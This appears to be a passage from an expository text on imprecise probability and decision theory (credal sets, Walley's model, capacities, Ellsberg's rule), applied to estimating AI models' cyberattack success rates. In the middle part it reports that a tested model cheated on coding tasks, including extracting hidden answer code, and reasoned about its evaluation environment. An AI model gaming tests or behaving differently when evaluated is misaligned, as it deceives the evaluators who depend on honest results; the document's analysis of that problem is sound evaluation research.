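Another complaint is that a person who is unsure of a probability has no obvious reason to be sure of her second-order distribution, the probabilities she gives to its possible values. She could add a third level, and a fourth, but *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) points out that she must stop somewhere, either at a distribution she treats as certain or at uncertainty she leaves unmeasured. A small error at a higher level can change a decision, just as an error at the first level can. The sceptical colleague's prior shows that this difficulty is real with ten attempts, though minor with a hundred.

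### When there is no objective chance

In the urn case, the second-order probabilities are about the urn's contents, and on "The Last Ones" they are about a success rate that more attempts would reveal. The claim that someone will use a certain model to shut down a hospital within the next year is different, because that year will happen only once. When it is over, the claim will be true or false, but nobody will be able to check whether its probability had been 0.02 or 0.05.

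Pearl, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, answers that being unsure of a probability means having in mind contingencies, each fairly likely to be true, that would change the probability substantially. Suppose a disreputable gambler hands you a coin. You think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is fair, a 10 per cent chance that its probability of heads is 0.6, and a 10 per cent chance that its probability of heads is 0.4. Your credence in heads is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. These are all ordinary credences about facts, such as whether the gambler tampered with the coin. If you then learn that he certainly did, but not in which direction, the mean stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.1, so your credence is less stable even though you have more evidence.

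For the hospital, the contingencies might include whether thieves obtain the model, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the hospital's staff would notice an intruder in time. An evaluator can give each a probability and say what her estimate would become if it were true. Readers can then argue about particular facts, which is easier than arguing about an abstract distribution.

However, the choice of contingencies matters a great deal. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if a coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, even a credence about an ordinary coin will jump to 0 or 1 once we learn whether it rang. Hardly anyone would say that this makes the original 0.5 poorly supported. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and counts its direct causes, along with other possible causes of whatever the person has observed. He grants that even then, people's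 sense of how sure they are can vary with the possibilities they spell out. For example, an evaluator who never thinks of stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may report a more stable estimate than a colleague who does.

She also cannot simply count the evidence she expects to receive. Pearl discusses a patient who has a 10 per cent probability of stomach cancer, based only on how common the disease is at the clinic. After many questions the figure may still be 10 per cent, but the doctor is now more willing to act on it, because further questions would hardly change it. If another patient refuses to answer anything, the doctor can be certain that questioning will not change that patient's 10 per cent either, but the figure has no more support than before.

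Lewis's most convenient form of report, how much the evaluator expects the estimate to change after another hour or five hours of work, doesn't distinguish strong evidence from an inability to get more. An evaluator might report "0.02, and five more hours would not move it" because they have an excellent record of similar attacks, or because they can't get more evidence, for example when the developer has denied them further access to the model. Lewis also suggests reporting an interval for a better-informed forecaster's estimate. This avoids the problem, because that forecaster can have evidence the evaluator will never get. But nobody can check the interval unless someone produces the better estimate, which may never happen.

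### Letting stability affect a choice

The simplest reply to the averaging objection is that people seldom face one isolated bet and can often collect more evidence first. Suppose two developers will each delay a release if the probability of success on the next attempt exceeds 0.35. The first has seen 3 successes in 10 attempts, so one more success would raise its credence to 0.385 and change its decision. The second has seen 33 in 100, so one more success would raise its credence only to 0.340. Another attempt is therefore useful to the first developer but, on its own, not to the second. Both can maximise expected utility throughout. This reply does not help when a decision cannot wait or no further evidence is available.

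The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji went further in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), and let the second-order distribution affect a single choice. In their model, a person works out the expected utility of an act under each possible probability function, as before. She then applies a function φ to each result before averaging:

V(act) = Σᵢ PP(Pᵢ) · φ(expected utility of the act under Pᵢ)

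If φ is a straight line, she ranks acts by expected utility. If φ is concave, flattening as it rises, a bad result under one Pᵢ lowers her valuation of an act more than an equally large good result under another raises it. She therefore dislikes acts whose expected utility depends heavily on which probability function is correct.

If φ is the square root and the prize has a utility of 1, a bet on either colour from Ellsberg's urn with 50 red and 50 black balls has a value of √0.5, or about 0.71. For a bettor who considers every possible mixture in his other urn equally likely, a bet on either colour from that urn has a value of about 0.66. She therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, as many people do.

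Suppose a developer gains 1 if the model's next attempt fails. With the same φ, the developer would treat this gamble as equivalent to a known 66.0 per cent chance of winning if the model has succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and to a known 66.6 per cent chance if it has succeeded in 33 of 100. Expected utility gives 66.7 per cent in both cases. The difference is small, but a more sharply curved φ would make it larger. The evidence does not determine the curve, because φ represents the person's attitude to uncertainty about probabilities. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore make different choices.

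Savage's followers would add that a concave φ is inconsistent with expected utility and would call the resulting preferences a mistake. Someone who accepts those preferences still has to supply the second-order distribution. For the hospital, she would have to get it from a list of contingencies, and omitting stolen model weights from the list could now change her decision even if her probability of an attack stayed the same.

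## Second view: report a range of probabilities

The evaluator and her sceptical colleague drew credences of 0.333 and 0.2 from the same ten attempts, and those attempts cannot show whose starting assumptions were right. Defenders of ranges conclude that an evaluator with so little evidence should report the lowest and highest probabilities it does not rule out, rather than a single figure. The gap between the two should shrink as the evidence grows.

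### Credal sets and two ways to read them

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's beliefs. Each function gives every claim a single probability and obeys the ordinary rules. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

lower P(*X*) = min *p*(*X*) and upper P(*X*) = max *p*(*X*), over every *p* in the set

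The lower probability is the minimum that the person's probability functions assign to a claim, and the upper probability is the maximum. If the functions' values approach a limit without reaching it, that limit counts as the minimum or maximum. The width of the range is the upper probability minus the lower. When the person learns something, she updates every function by Bayes's theorem and takes the new minimum and maximum.

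Every function gives not-*X* a probability of 1 − *p*(*X*), so if the probability that a model succeeds ranges from 0.25 to 0.42, the probability that it fails ranges from 0.58 to 0.75. A claim and its negation always have ranges of the same width, just as Keynes required them to have the same weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each probability function in the set is one member's opinion, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If they all think an attack is more likely to succeed on one network than on another, so does she. If they disagree, she has no view on which is more likely, which differs from thinking the two equally likely. Someone who values two bets equally will prefer one as soon as its prize goes up by a pound, but someone who is undecided between them may stay undecided.

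The two bounds only summarise the committee's views. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. Every member agrees that these two probabilities add up to 2/3, but a reader couldn't work that out from the two ranges alone.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) helped give the subject its name, interpreted lower and upper probabilities through bets. Take a ticket that pays £100 if the model's next attempt succeeds. The lower probability sets the highest price at which a person will buy the ticket, and the upper probability sets the lowest price at which she will sell it. With a range of 0.25 to 0.417, she will buy at £25 or less, sell at £41.70 or more, and do neither in between. A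 person with a single credence of 0.333 should be willing to buy just below £33.30 and sell just above it. The prices must also be consistent with each other. Someone who pays £60 for a ticket on success and £60 for a ticket on failure spends £120 and gets back £100, whatever happens. Prices that meet Walley's full set of consistency conditions always match the bounds of some credal set.

The betting version can misrepresent how much evidence an evaluator has. People may want a wide gap between their buying and selling prices because they suspect that the other party knows more than they do. An evaluator betting against a model's developer has good reason to suspect this, and may widen the gap even though her own evidence hasn't changed. The committee version avoids this problem, but it leaves open who should sit on the committee.

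### Why thin evidence may not support one number

Walley himself argued that when we have hardly any information, we cannot expect to find a single most probable hypothesis, however clever or thorough we are: "There are limits to the power of reason." A defender of precise credences can reply that someone with so little information should treat all the possibilities as equally likely, as a uniform prior does. But the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a model will need between 1 and 10 hours to take over a network, which is the same as knowing that its speed is between 0.1 and 1 network per hour. If she treats every length of time as equally likely, the probability that it finishes within 5.5 hours is 0.5. If she treats every speed as equally likely, the same probability is about 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this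 form of argument to the philosopher Jake Chandler. A credal set can contain both distributions, so the evaluator does not have to choose between the two descriptions.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who made the averaging objection to second-order probabilities, thought that the probability of a single event should come from the known frequency of such events in a class of similar cases. We seldom know these frequencies exactly. If the data show only that between 25 and 40 per cent of similar attacks succeed, a credence of 0.333 is more precise than the data justify.

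Isaac Levi, also a philosopher, distinguished two cases that people confuse. A person may have an exact credence but be unable to state it, much as she may not know her exact height. Or she may have no exact credence, because her evidence doesn't support one. Levi thought the second case was the interesting one. He differs here from Carr, whose evaluator has a precise credence but doubts whether her evidence supports it.

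Levi also used sets to represent disagreement. Suppose two advisers agree that a model's two safeguards would fail independently of each other, but the first gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the second gives each 2/3. If we average their opinions, each safeguard has a 1/2 probability of failing, and the probability that both fail is 5/18, or about 0.28. Independence would require 0.25, so the average contradicts the advisers' shared view that the failures are independent. A credal set containing both opinions keeps the independence and gives a range from 1/9 to 4/9 for the probability that both fail. Defenders of averaging reasonably reply that anyone unsure which adviser is right should treat one safeguard's failure as evidence for the second adviser's view, and should then think the other safeguard more likely to fail.

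Ranges can also arise when every input is exact. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 probability of getting access to a model, and the model has a 0.6 probability of being able to break into a certain network. If nobody knows how the two are related, the probability of both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The usual figure of 0.3 assumes they are independent. Narrowing the range would take evidence about how the two are related, such as whether attackers who get access tend to do so before the developer has strengthened the model. More evidence about either probability on its own would not narrow it.

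Miriam Schoenfield, another philosopher, replies that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that real people may fail to reach it only because they cannot do the necessary calculations. This explanation fits the panel with 2,000 pages of conflicting test reports, but it fits a coin of unknown bias less well because there is almost nothing to calculate.

### Walley's model for a count of successes

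These arguments support using a range, but they don't determine how wide it should be. For repeated trials, Walley's imprecise beta model gives an exact answer. Imagine a committee whose members each begin as if they had already seen *s* attempts. The number *s* is the same for all of them, but they disagree about the share *t* of those imaginary attempts that succeeded, and every share between 0 and 1 has a member to defend it. After *k* successes in *n* real attempts, the credence of each member in the next success is

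(*k* + *s*·*t*) / (*n* + *s*)

The most pessimistic member remembers *s* failures and the most optimistic remembers *s* successes, so

lower probability = *k* / (*n* + *s*)

upper probability = (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*)

width = *s* / (*n* + *s*)

With *s* = 2, the evaluator with the uniform prior is the member who remembers one success and one failure.

| Record | Range with *s* = 1 | Range with *s* = 2 | Width with *s* = 2 |
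|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.273 to 0.364 | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 6 in 10 | 0.545 to 0.636 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.297 to 0.307 | 0.294 to 0.314 | 0.020 |

The position of the range follows the balance of the evidence, and its width depends only on *s* and the number of attempts. Every further attempt narrows the range, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. For evidence of this one kind, the range therefore narrows whenever Keynes would say that weight increases.

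Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, extended the model to any number of possible outcomes and called it the imprecise Dirichlet model. He wanted conclusions that do not depend on how the investigator sorts the outcomes. Suppose the evaluator divides the failed attempts into those that got past the halfway point and those that did not. A uniform prior over three outcomes gives the next full takeover a probability of 4/13, or 0.308, instead of 0.333, although only her list of outcomes has changed. Walley's range stays at 0.25 to 0.417 however she divides the failures. In his own example, he draws six marbles from a bag of unknown contents, and one is red. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 0.125 to 0.375, whatever other colours the bag may hold.

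The analyst chooses *s* and cannot use the data to correct it. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) describes *s* as the number of observations needed to halve the range's initial width. If *s* is close to 0, one success in one attempt makes the analyst nearly certain that the next attempt will succeed. If *s* is very large, she learns almost nothing from any realistic test. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, partly because the resulting ranges include the answers from many other methods that try to assume nothing in advance.

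One of those methods is the classical significance test. The 17 per cent chance that a model with a true success rate of one half does no better than 3 in 10 assumes that the testers planned ten attempts. If they had planned to stop at the third success, and it came on the tenth attempt, the corresponding figure would be 9 per cent. Many statisticians dislike this dependence on what the testers intended. With *s* = 1, Walley's model puts the probability that the true rate is at least one half between 0.055 and 0.172, a range that contains both figures. Bernard proves a general result of this kind, which is a strong reason not to set *s* below 1. He has no equally strong reason for an upper limit, and he describes the choice of *s* as "not settled yet". In *Learning from multinomial data*, Frank Coolen and Thomas Augustin offer a rival method that also produces lower and upper probabilities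 for the next observation but assumes nothing about the number of possible outcomes.

With *s* = 2, the sceptical colleague's credence of 0.2 lies outside the range of 0.25 to 0.417, because her eight imaginary failures amount to a firmer opinion than anyone on the committee holds. Including her credence would require an *s* of at least 5, which would widen the range to between 0.2 and 0.533. The model allows for any starting opinion, but only if it is weakly held. Two laboratories that use different values of *s* will also report ranges of different widths for the same record, so readers need to know *s* to compare them.

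The formula for the width applies to the next attempt, and the range for other claims can stay wide even after many attempts. Suppose a model fails 100 times out of 100. With *s* = 1, the probability that it succeeds on the next attempt runs from 0 to about 0.01. But by Bernard's formulas, the probability that its true success rate is above one in a thousand runs from 0 to 0.905. We would expect a hundred failures from a model that succeeds once in two thousand attempts, as well as from one that never succeeds. The second claim matters to an attacker who can make ten thousand attempts, and the hundred failures are very weak evidence about it.

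### How a range differs from an interval

Readers may mistake "0.25 to 0.417" for a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. A 95 per cent credible interval contains the true rate with probability 0.95, given a single prior. Both are intervals for an unknown success rate. Walley's range instead contains each committee member's credence that the next attempt will succeed, and it has no 95 per cent level.

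| Record | Credal range (*s* = 2) | 95% confidence interval | 95% credible interval (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.067 to 0.652 | 0.109 to 0.610 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.294 to 0.314 | 0.212 to 0.400 | 0.219 to 0.396 |

The confidence intervals use the standard exact method for counts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 makes the credal range about eight and a half times narrower, but the other two intervals only about three times narrower. The width of a credal range is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, while the width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. After 100 attempts, the committee members nearly agree on the probability that the next attempt will succeed, although each still thinks the true rate could easily be 0.25 or 0.35.

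With *s* = 2, the credal ranges for the April and May scores on "The Last Ones" are 0.25 to 0.417 and 0.5 to 0.667. Because these ranges do not overlap, a reader who mistook them for confidence intervals would conclude that the newer checkpoint is clearly better at this network, which the two scores alone do not establish. A report that gives a credal range should therefore also give an interval for the success rate, or at least the number of attempts.

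### Precision as a measure of weight

Kyburg proposed in 1961 that the width of a probability range could measure the weight of evidence. In 1968 he limited the proposal to evidence "of the same sort". Peden revives it and drops the limit. His measure is

weight = 1 − (upper probability − lower probability)

so a single exact probability has a weight of 1 and a range from 0 to 1 has a weight of 0.

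The ranges come from Kyburg's own theory, Evidential Probability, which has no committee and no *s*. It starts from the classes of similar cases to which an event belongs, and from what is known about frequencies in each class. The ranges for two classes conflict if neither contains the other. Three rules then apply in order:

1. If a frequency for the whole process conflicts with one for only part of it, use the first. For example, if a die decides which of two decks a card comes from, use the frequency for the die and the card together.
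2. If the frequency in a narrower class conflicts with the frequency in a wider one that includes it, use the narrower class.
3. If one remaining range lies inside all the others, use that one. Otherwise, use the shortest range that covers them all.

Two people with the same evidence and the same vocabulary must get the same range. Peden considers this an advantage because neither can change the weight by choosing a different prior.

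Peden uses the measure to answer Popper's paradox of ideal evidence. Before the report of 3,000 evenly divided tosses, someone who knows nothing about the coin has a range from 0 to 1, and so a weight of 0. After it, if she accepts that the coin's long-run frequency is within 3 percentage points of one half, she has a range from 0.47 to 0.53 and a weight of 0.94. Evidence can therefore be relevant by moving the range or by changing its width, and the tosses narrow it. This also blocks Carnap's objection to Keynes's definition of relevance. Learning "there is a planet beyond Pluto or dark energy exists" supplies no new frequency for dark energy, so the range doesn't change and the statement is irrelevant.

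The answer works less well for a person who already knows that coins of this type land heads exactly half the time. Her weight is 1 before she sees any tosses, and 3,000 tosses cannot raise it. Peden accepts this, holding that the tosses make her existing evidence more reliable and that reliability is a separate quality his measure does not cover. His position is consistent, but most people would say she has gained a good deal of evidence, and his measure does not register any of it.

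The third rule causes more trouble for new AI models. Suppose that between 10 and 20 per cent of attempts by all recent models succeed on one kind of network. If a new checkpoint's own record supports a range from 25 to 40 per cent, the two ranges conflict and the evaluator uses the checkpoint's own. If its record is so short that it supports only a range from 5 to 90 per cent, the ranges do not conflict, because the wider one contains the narrower. The evaluator must then use 10 to 20 per cent, which gives her estimate a weight of 0.9 although she has hardly tested the checkpoint. Peden's reason for the rule is that every attempt also belongs to a class that contains only itself, in which the frequency of success is unknown. If the narrowest class always came first, every range would run from 0 to 1. He adds that, in his example, he has no reason to think the narrower class unusual. An evaluator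 of a new checkpoint often does have such a reason, because its developer has been training it to do better than earlier models.

Peden's weights also depend on the margin of error that the evaluator accepts. If she uses the 95 per cent confidence interval for the checkpoint's frequency of success, 3 successes in 10 attempts have a weight of 0.41 and 30 in 100 have a weight of 0.81. Applying the same subtraction to Walley's ranges with *s* = 2 gives 0.83 and 0.98. Both methods give the larger record more weight, but a weight of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

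### What the width leaves out

The formulas assume that the evaluator records every outcome correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) dropped that assumption from Walley's model in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*. With *s* = 2 and two successes in two attempts, the original model gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the probability of another success. If there is any chance, however small, of recording a failure as a success and a success as a failure, the range is 0 to 1 after any number of attempts. This is because, however many successes are recorded, some committee member was certain enough at the start that the model never succeeds to attribute them all to recording errors. In an example with 35 observations, only members whose starting credence was above about 0.99999 bring the upper probability to 1.

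An evaluator could exclude those members, but then her range before the first attempt would no longer run from 0 to 1, and she would have to justify the cutoffs she chose. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found the same difficulty in a much wider class of models. They apply this finding to medical tests, where a doctor sees the test result but never the disease itself. Tests of dangerous capabilities are similar, because the evaluator sees a score and not the ability she wants to know about. She can report the narrow ranges in the tables above only if she treats the score as what she wants to know.

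A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count cheating, as a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test included over 100 coding tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

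| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest. One could report "11 to over 270 hours" as a range, with one committee member for each scoring method, but its width would depend little on the number of attempts. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the first confidence interval but would not bring the first and third estimates together. They might improve the second estimate, because discarding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, and some new attempts might not involve cheating. METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust. It judged that the model was not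 far ahead of its best competitors, based on evidence outside the table: other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

The right method depends on the claim. An attempt that involved cheating is a failure if the claim is that the model will complete assigned work as instructed. But it provides very little evidence about whether the model could have done the work honestly, because nobody saw what it would have done without cheating. Counting these attempts as failures may therefore understate the model's ability. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different score from the same model.

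Running more attempts doesn't ensure that a test brings out all that a model can do. A thousand attempts on "The Last Ones" at the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens would give a very narrow range for the probability of success at that limit, but no range for success with ten times as many tokens. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, repeating the tests will narrow the range without making it less misleading.

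An evaluator can include such doubts by adding members who hold them to the committee. Suppose the April checkpoint had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts on "The Last Ones", and she wants a range for its success against a similar network with active defenders. One member thinks defenders would stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, and another thinks they would stop none. With *s* = 2, the range runs from about 0.03 to 0.31, compared with 0.294 to 0.314 for the undefended network. Nine hundred more attempts on the undefended network, at the same success rate, would narrow the range only to 0.03 to 0.30. To narrow it further, she would have to test the model against defenders.

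## Third view: degrees of belief that do not add up to one

An evaluator who reports a range of probabilities has a lower bound for success and another for failure, and the two usually add up to less than one. Some economists instead give each claim a single degree of belief, and let the degrees for success and failure add up to less than one. Someone who has hardly tested a model might believe to degree 0.2 that it could take over a defended network and to degree 0.5 that it could not. If her beliefs had to add up to one, believing in success to degree 0.2 would commit her to believing in failure to degree 0.8, even if she had seen little evidence of failure.

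The economist David Schmeidler argued for degrees of belief that do not add up to one in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). Like Popper, he objected that a probability can be one half whether it rests on little information or a lot. Under Schmeidler's approach, a person with little, evenly balanced information could give a claim and its negation a belief of 3/7 each. The missing 1/7 would indicate how confident she was in her assessment.

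### Capacities and the missing belief

A capacity *v* gives every claim a number between 0 and 1 and obeys two rules:

- An impossible claim gets 0 and a certain one gets 1.
- If *A* entails *B*, then v(*A*) is no greater than v(*B*).

Ordinary probability adds a third rule, that when *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the probability of "*A* or *B*" is the sum of their probabilities. A capacity need not obey it. The non-additivity of a capacity for a claim *A* is

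1 − v(*A*) − v(not-*A*)

which is 0.3 for the defended network. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, use this quantity as a measure of uncertainty aversion. Schmeidler took the missing belief to show how well informed a person is, whereas their name for it suggests how much she dislikes being uninformed.

In a market, their measure gives the gap between a person's buying and selling prices. With beliefs of 0.2 in success and 0.5 in failure, the evaluator will buy a ticket that pays £100 on success for less than £20 and sell one for more than £50. The £30 gap is the non-additivity, 0.3, multiplied by the £100 prize. In an earlier working paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), Dow and Werlang showed that greater uncertainty aversion widens this gap, while expected utility predicts only one price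 at which an investor neither buys nor sells.

The lower probabilities of a credal set always form a capacity. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, Walley's model with *s* = 2 gives lower probabilities of 0.25 for success and 0.583 for failure. Their sum falls short of one by 0.167, which is the width of the range between the lower and upper probabilities of success.

### Expected value without additivity

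The usual formula for expected value can give wrong answers when degrees of belief do not add up to one. Suppose a test can end in a full takeover, in progress past the halfway point, or in early failure. An evaluator has a belief of 0.2 in each outcome, 0.6 that one of any given two will occur, and 1 that one of the three will occur. If she weighted the payoff in each outcome by her belief in that outcome, she would value a contract that pays £100 whatever happens at only £60.

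The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, avoids this by using a person's degree of belief that she will get *at least* each amount. Suppose a contract pays her £100 for a full takeover, £40 for progress past halfway and nothing for early failure. For simplicity, assume each extra pound matters equally to her.

1. Rank the outcomes from the highest payment to the lowest: takeover, halfway, early failure.
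2. Find her belief that she will get at least each payment: 0.2 for £100, 0.6 for £40 and 1 for £0.
3. Give each outcome a weight equal to that belief minus the belief that she will get something better: 0.2, then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
4. Multiply each payment by its weight and add: £20 + £16 + £0 = £36.

The weights always add up to one, so a contract that pays £100 whatever happens is now worth £100. If the capacity is an ordinary probability function, the result is the ordinary expected value.

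An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as on the outcome itself. A second contract reverses the payments, with nothing for a takeover, £40 for halfway and £100 for early failure. It is also worth £36, but early failure now has a weight of 0.2 and a takeover has 0.4. Someone who holds both contracts gets £80 for halfway and £100 for either other outcome. She is sure of £80 and believes to degree 0.6 that she will get £20 more, so the pair is worth £92, compared with £72 for the two contracts valued separately. Holding both removes most of her exposure to what she does not know, because each contract pays well where the other pays badly.

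Schmeidler built his theory around this effect. Under a standard axiom of expected utility, anyone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after mixing both with a third bet in the same proportions. Schmeidler requires this only when the three bets are comonotonic, which means that no two of them rank any pair of outcomes in opposite orders, so they cannot hedge each other. A person who obeys this weaker axiom, and some more familiar ones, chooses as if maximising a Choquet integral.

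Degrees of belief that do not add up to one explain why many people prefer to bet on Ellsberg's known urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Suppose a bettor gives each colour a belief of 0.5 in the known urn and 0.4 in the unknown one. A bet that pays £100 on either colour is then worth £50 from the known urn and £40 from the unknown one. Itzhak Gilboa, who reached a similar theory by weakening Savage's axioms, used a more extreme example in which a bet on either colour is worth 5 from the known urn and nothing from the unknown one.

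### When a capacity matches a credal set

A capacity is convex if, for any two claims,

v(*A* or *B*) + v(*A* and *B*) ≥ v(*A*) + v(*B*)

The core of a capacity is the set of all probability functions that give every claim at least the value the capacity gives it. If a capacity is convex, its core is not empty, the lowest probability that the core gives each claim equals the capacity's value for that claim, and the Choquet integral of any bet equals the bet's lowest expected value across the core. The capacity for the three test outcomes is convex, and its core contains every probability function that gives each outcome between 0.2 and 0.4. The function in the core that gives the first contract its lowest expected value assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which are the Choquet weights. For convex capacities, the third view therefore amounts to the second view combined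 with a cautious rule that judges each bet by its lowest expected value.

Some credal sets do not come from a convex capacity. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 0.5 probability of getting access to a model, the model has a 0.6 probability of being able to break into a network, and nobody knows how the two are related. The lower probability that both are true is 0.1, and the lower probability that at least one is true is 0.6. These add up to 0.7, but convexity would require at least 1.1. If a contract pays £100 for each of the two claims that turns out true, every member of the committee values it at £110, but the Choquet integral of the lower probabilities is only £70. The integral is lower because it combines the two lower probabilities, even though the probability that both claims are true is lowest when the probability that at least one is true is highest.

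Even if the beliefs in each claim and its negation add up to less than one, there may be no corresponding credal set. If the evaluator gave each of the three test outcomes a belief of 0.1 and each pair of outcomes a belief of 0.8, the beliefs in any claim and its negation would add up to 0.9. But the probabilities of the three pairs always add up to 2, so they cannot all be at least 0.8, and the core would be empty.

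### Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg had proposed a rule that represents confidence separately from probability. In the 1961 paper that introduced his urns, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he describes a person with a best estimate of the probabilities and a set of other estimates that she also finds reasonable. Her confidence in the best estimate is a number ρ between 0 and 1. She gives each act the index

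ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate)

and chooses the act with the highest index.

Ellsberg's example uses the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet is worth 6 and a losing bet 0, and the best estimate of each colour's probability is one third.

| Bet wins on | Best estimate | Worst case | Index if ρ = 1/4 | Index if ρ = 3/4 |
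|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At either level of confidence, she prefers red to black but prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which adding the same prize on yellow to both bets should not reverse her preference. As she draws samples from the urn and her confidence rises towards 1, the differences disappear.

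Ellsberg imagines a follower of Savage objecting that the person counts the worst possibilities twice, because her best estimate already includes them. The person replies that she knows her estimate is based on little evidence. She would back it if they were betting pennies, but with more at stake she wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg adds that many sophisticated people kept to such choices after thinking them over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. This makes the choices harder to dismiss as slips, though it does not show that they are right.

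He calls this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the person acts as if the worst were somewhat more likely than she believes but does not expect it to happen. Her confidence depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of her information, so she can have plenty of evidence and still have low confidence if that evidence conflicts.

Suppose the evaluator applies this rule after 3 successes in 10 attempts, with a best estimate of 0.333, a reasonable range of 0.25 to 0.417, and ρ = 0.5. She values a £100 ticket on success at £29.20 and one on failure at £62.50. These values imply beliefs of 0.292 and 0.625, whose sum falls 0.083 short of one. The shortfall under Ellsberg's rule is (1 − ρ) times the width of the range, so a wide range with high confidence can produce the same shortfall as a narrow range with low confidence.

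### Neo-additive capacities

Ellsberg mentioned that some people might give extra weight to the best case instead of the worst. The economists Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, allow for both. For any claim *A* that is neither impossible nor certain, their neo-additive capacity is

v(*A*) = δα + (1 − δ)π(*A*)

Here π is an ordinary probability function, 1 − δ is the person's confidence in it, and α is her optimism, from 0 to 1. Her value for a bet is

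(1 − δ) × (expected value under π) + δ × [α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome)]

Unlike Ellsberg's rule, this one uses the best and worst of all possible outcomes, with no set of reasonable estimates to limit them. *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind* (2003), an earlier version by the same economists, uses the extra weight on both extremes to explain why one person may buy both insurance and a lottery ticket.

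Suppose an evaluator's probability of success is 0.3 and her confidence in it is 0.6, so δ is 0.4. If she has no optimism, her belief in success is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and her belief in failure is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If α is 0.5, each belief rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Confidence (1 − δ) | Optimism (α) | Belief in success | Belief in failure | Non-additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
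| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

In the third row her beliefs add up to one although her confidence is as low as in the first. A reader would take 0.38 for an ordinary probability, and would be wrong both about how well supported she thinks it is and about the estimate itself, which is still 0.3. The second and fifth rows have the same non-additivity with different confidence. Adding the two beliefs gives 2δα + (1 − δ), so

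non-additivity = δ(1 − 2α)

Schmeidler's missing belief therefore depends both on how well supported a person thinks her estimate is and on her attitude to uncertainty. It measures confidence only among people whose optimism is known and equal, and when α is 0.5 it does not measure confidence at all. Two evaluators who have read the same test logs and trust them equally can report different amounts of missing belief because one is more cautious.

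Even with optimism fixed at 0, δ can be read in more than one way. *Worst-case expected utility* (2015) derives this special case from how people deal with contingencies they have not foreseen. They add to their list of possibilities one in which whatever they choose turns out as badly as it can, and then maximise ordinary expected utility. On this account, a δ of 0.4 is the probability that something not on their original list will happen. An evaluator who suspects that her tests missed an important way to attack a network might find this a natural description of her doubts, but δ would then express a belief about the world rather than a rating of her evidence.

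### Separating belief from attitude

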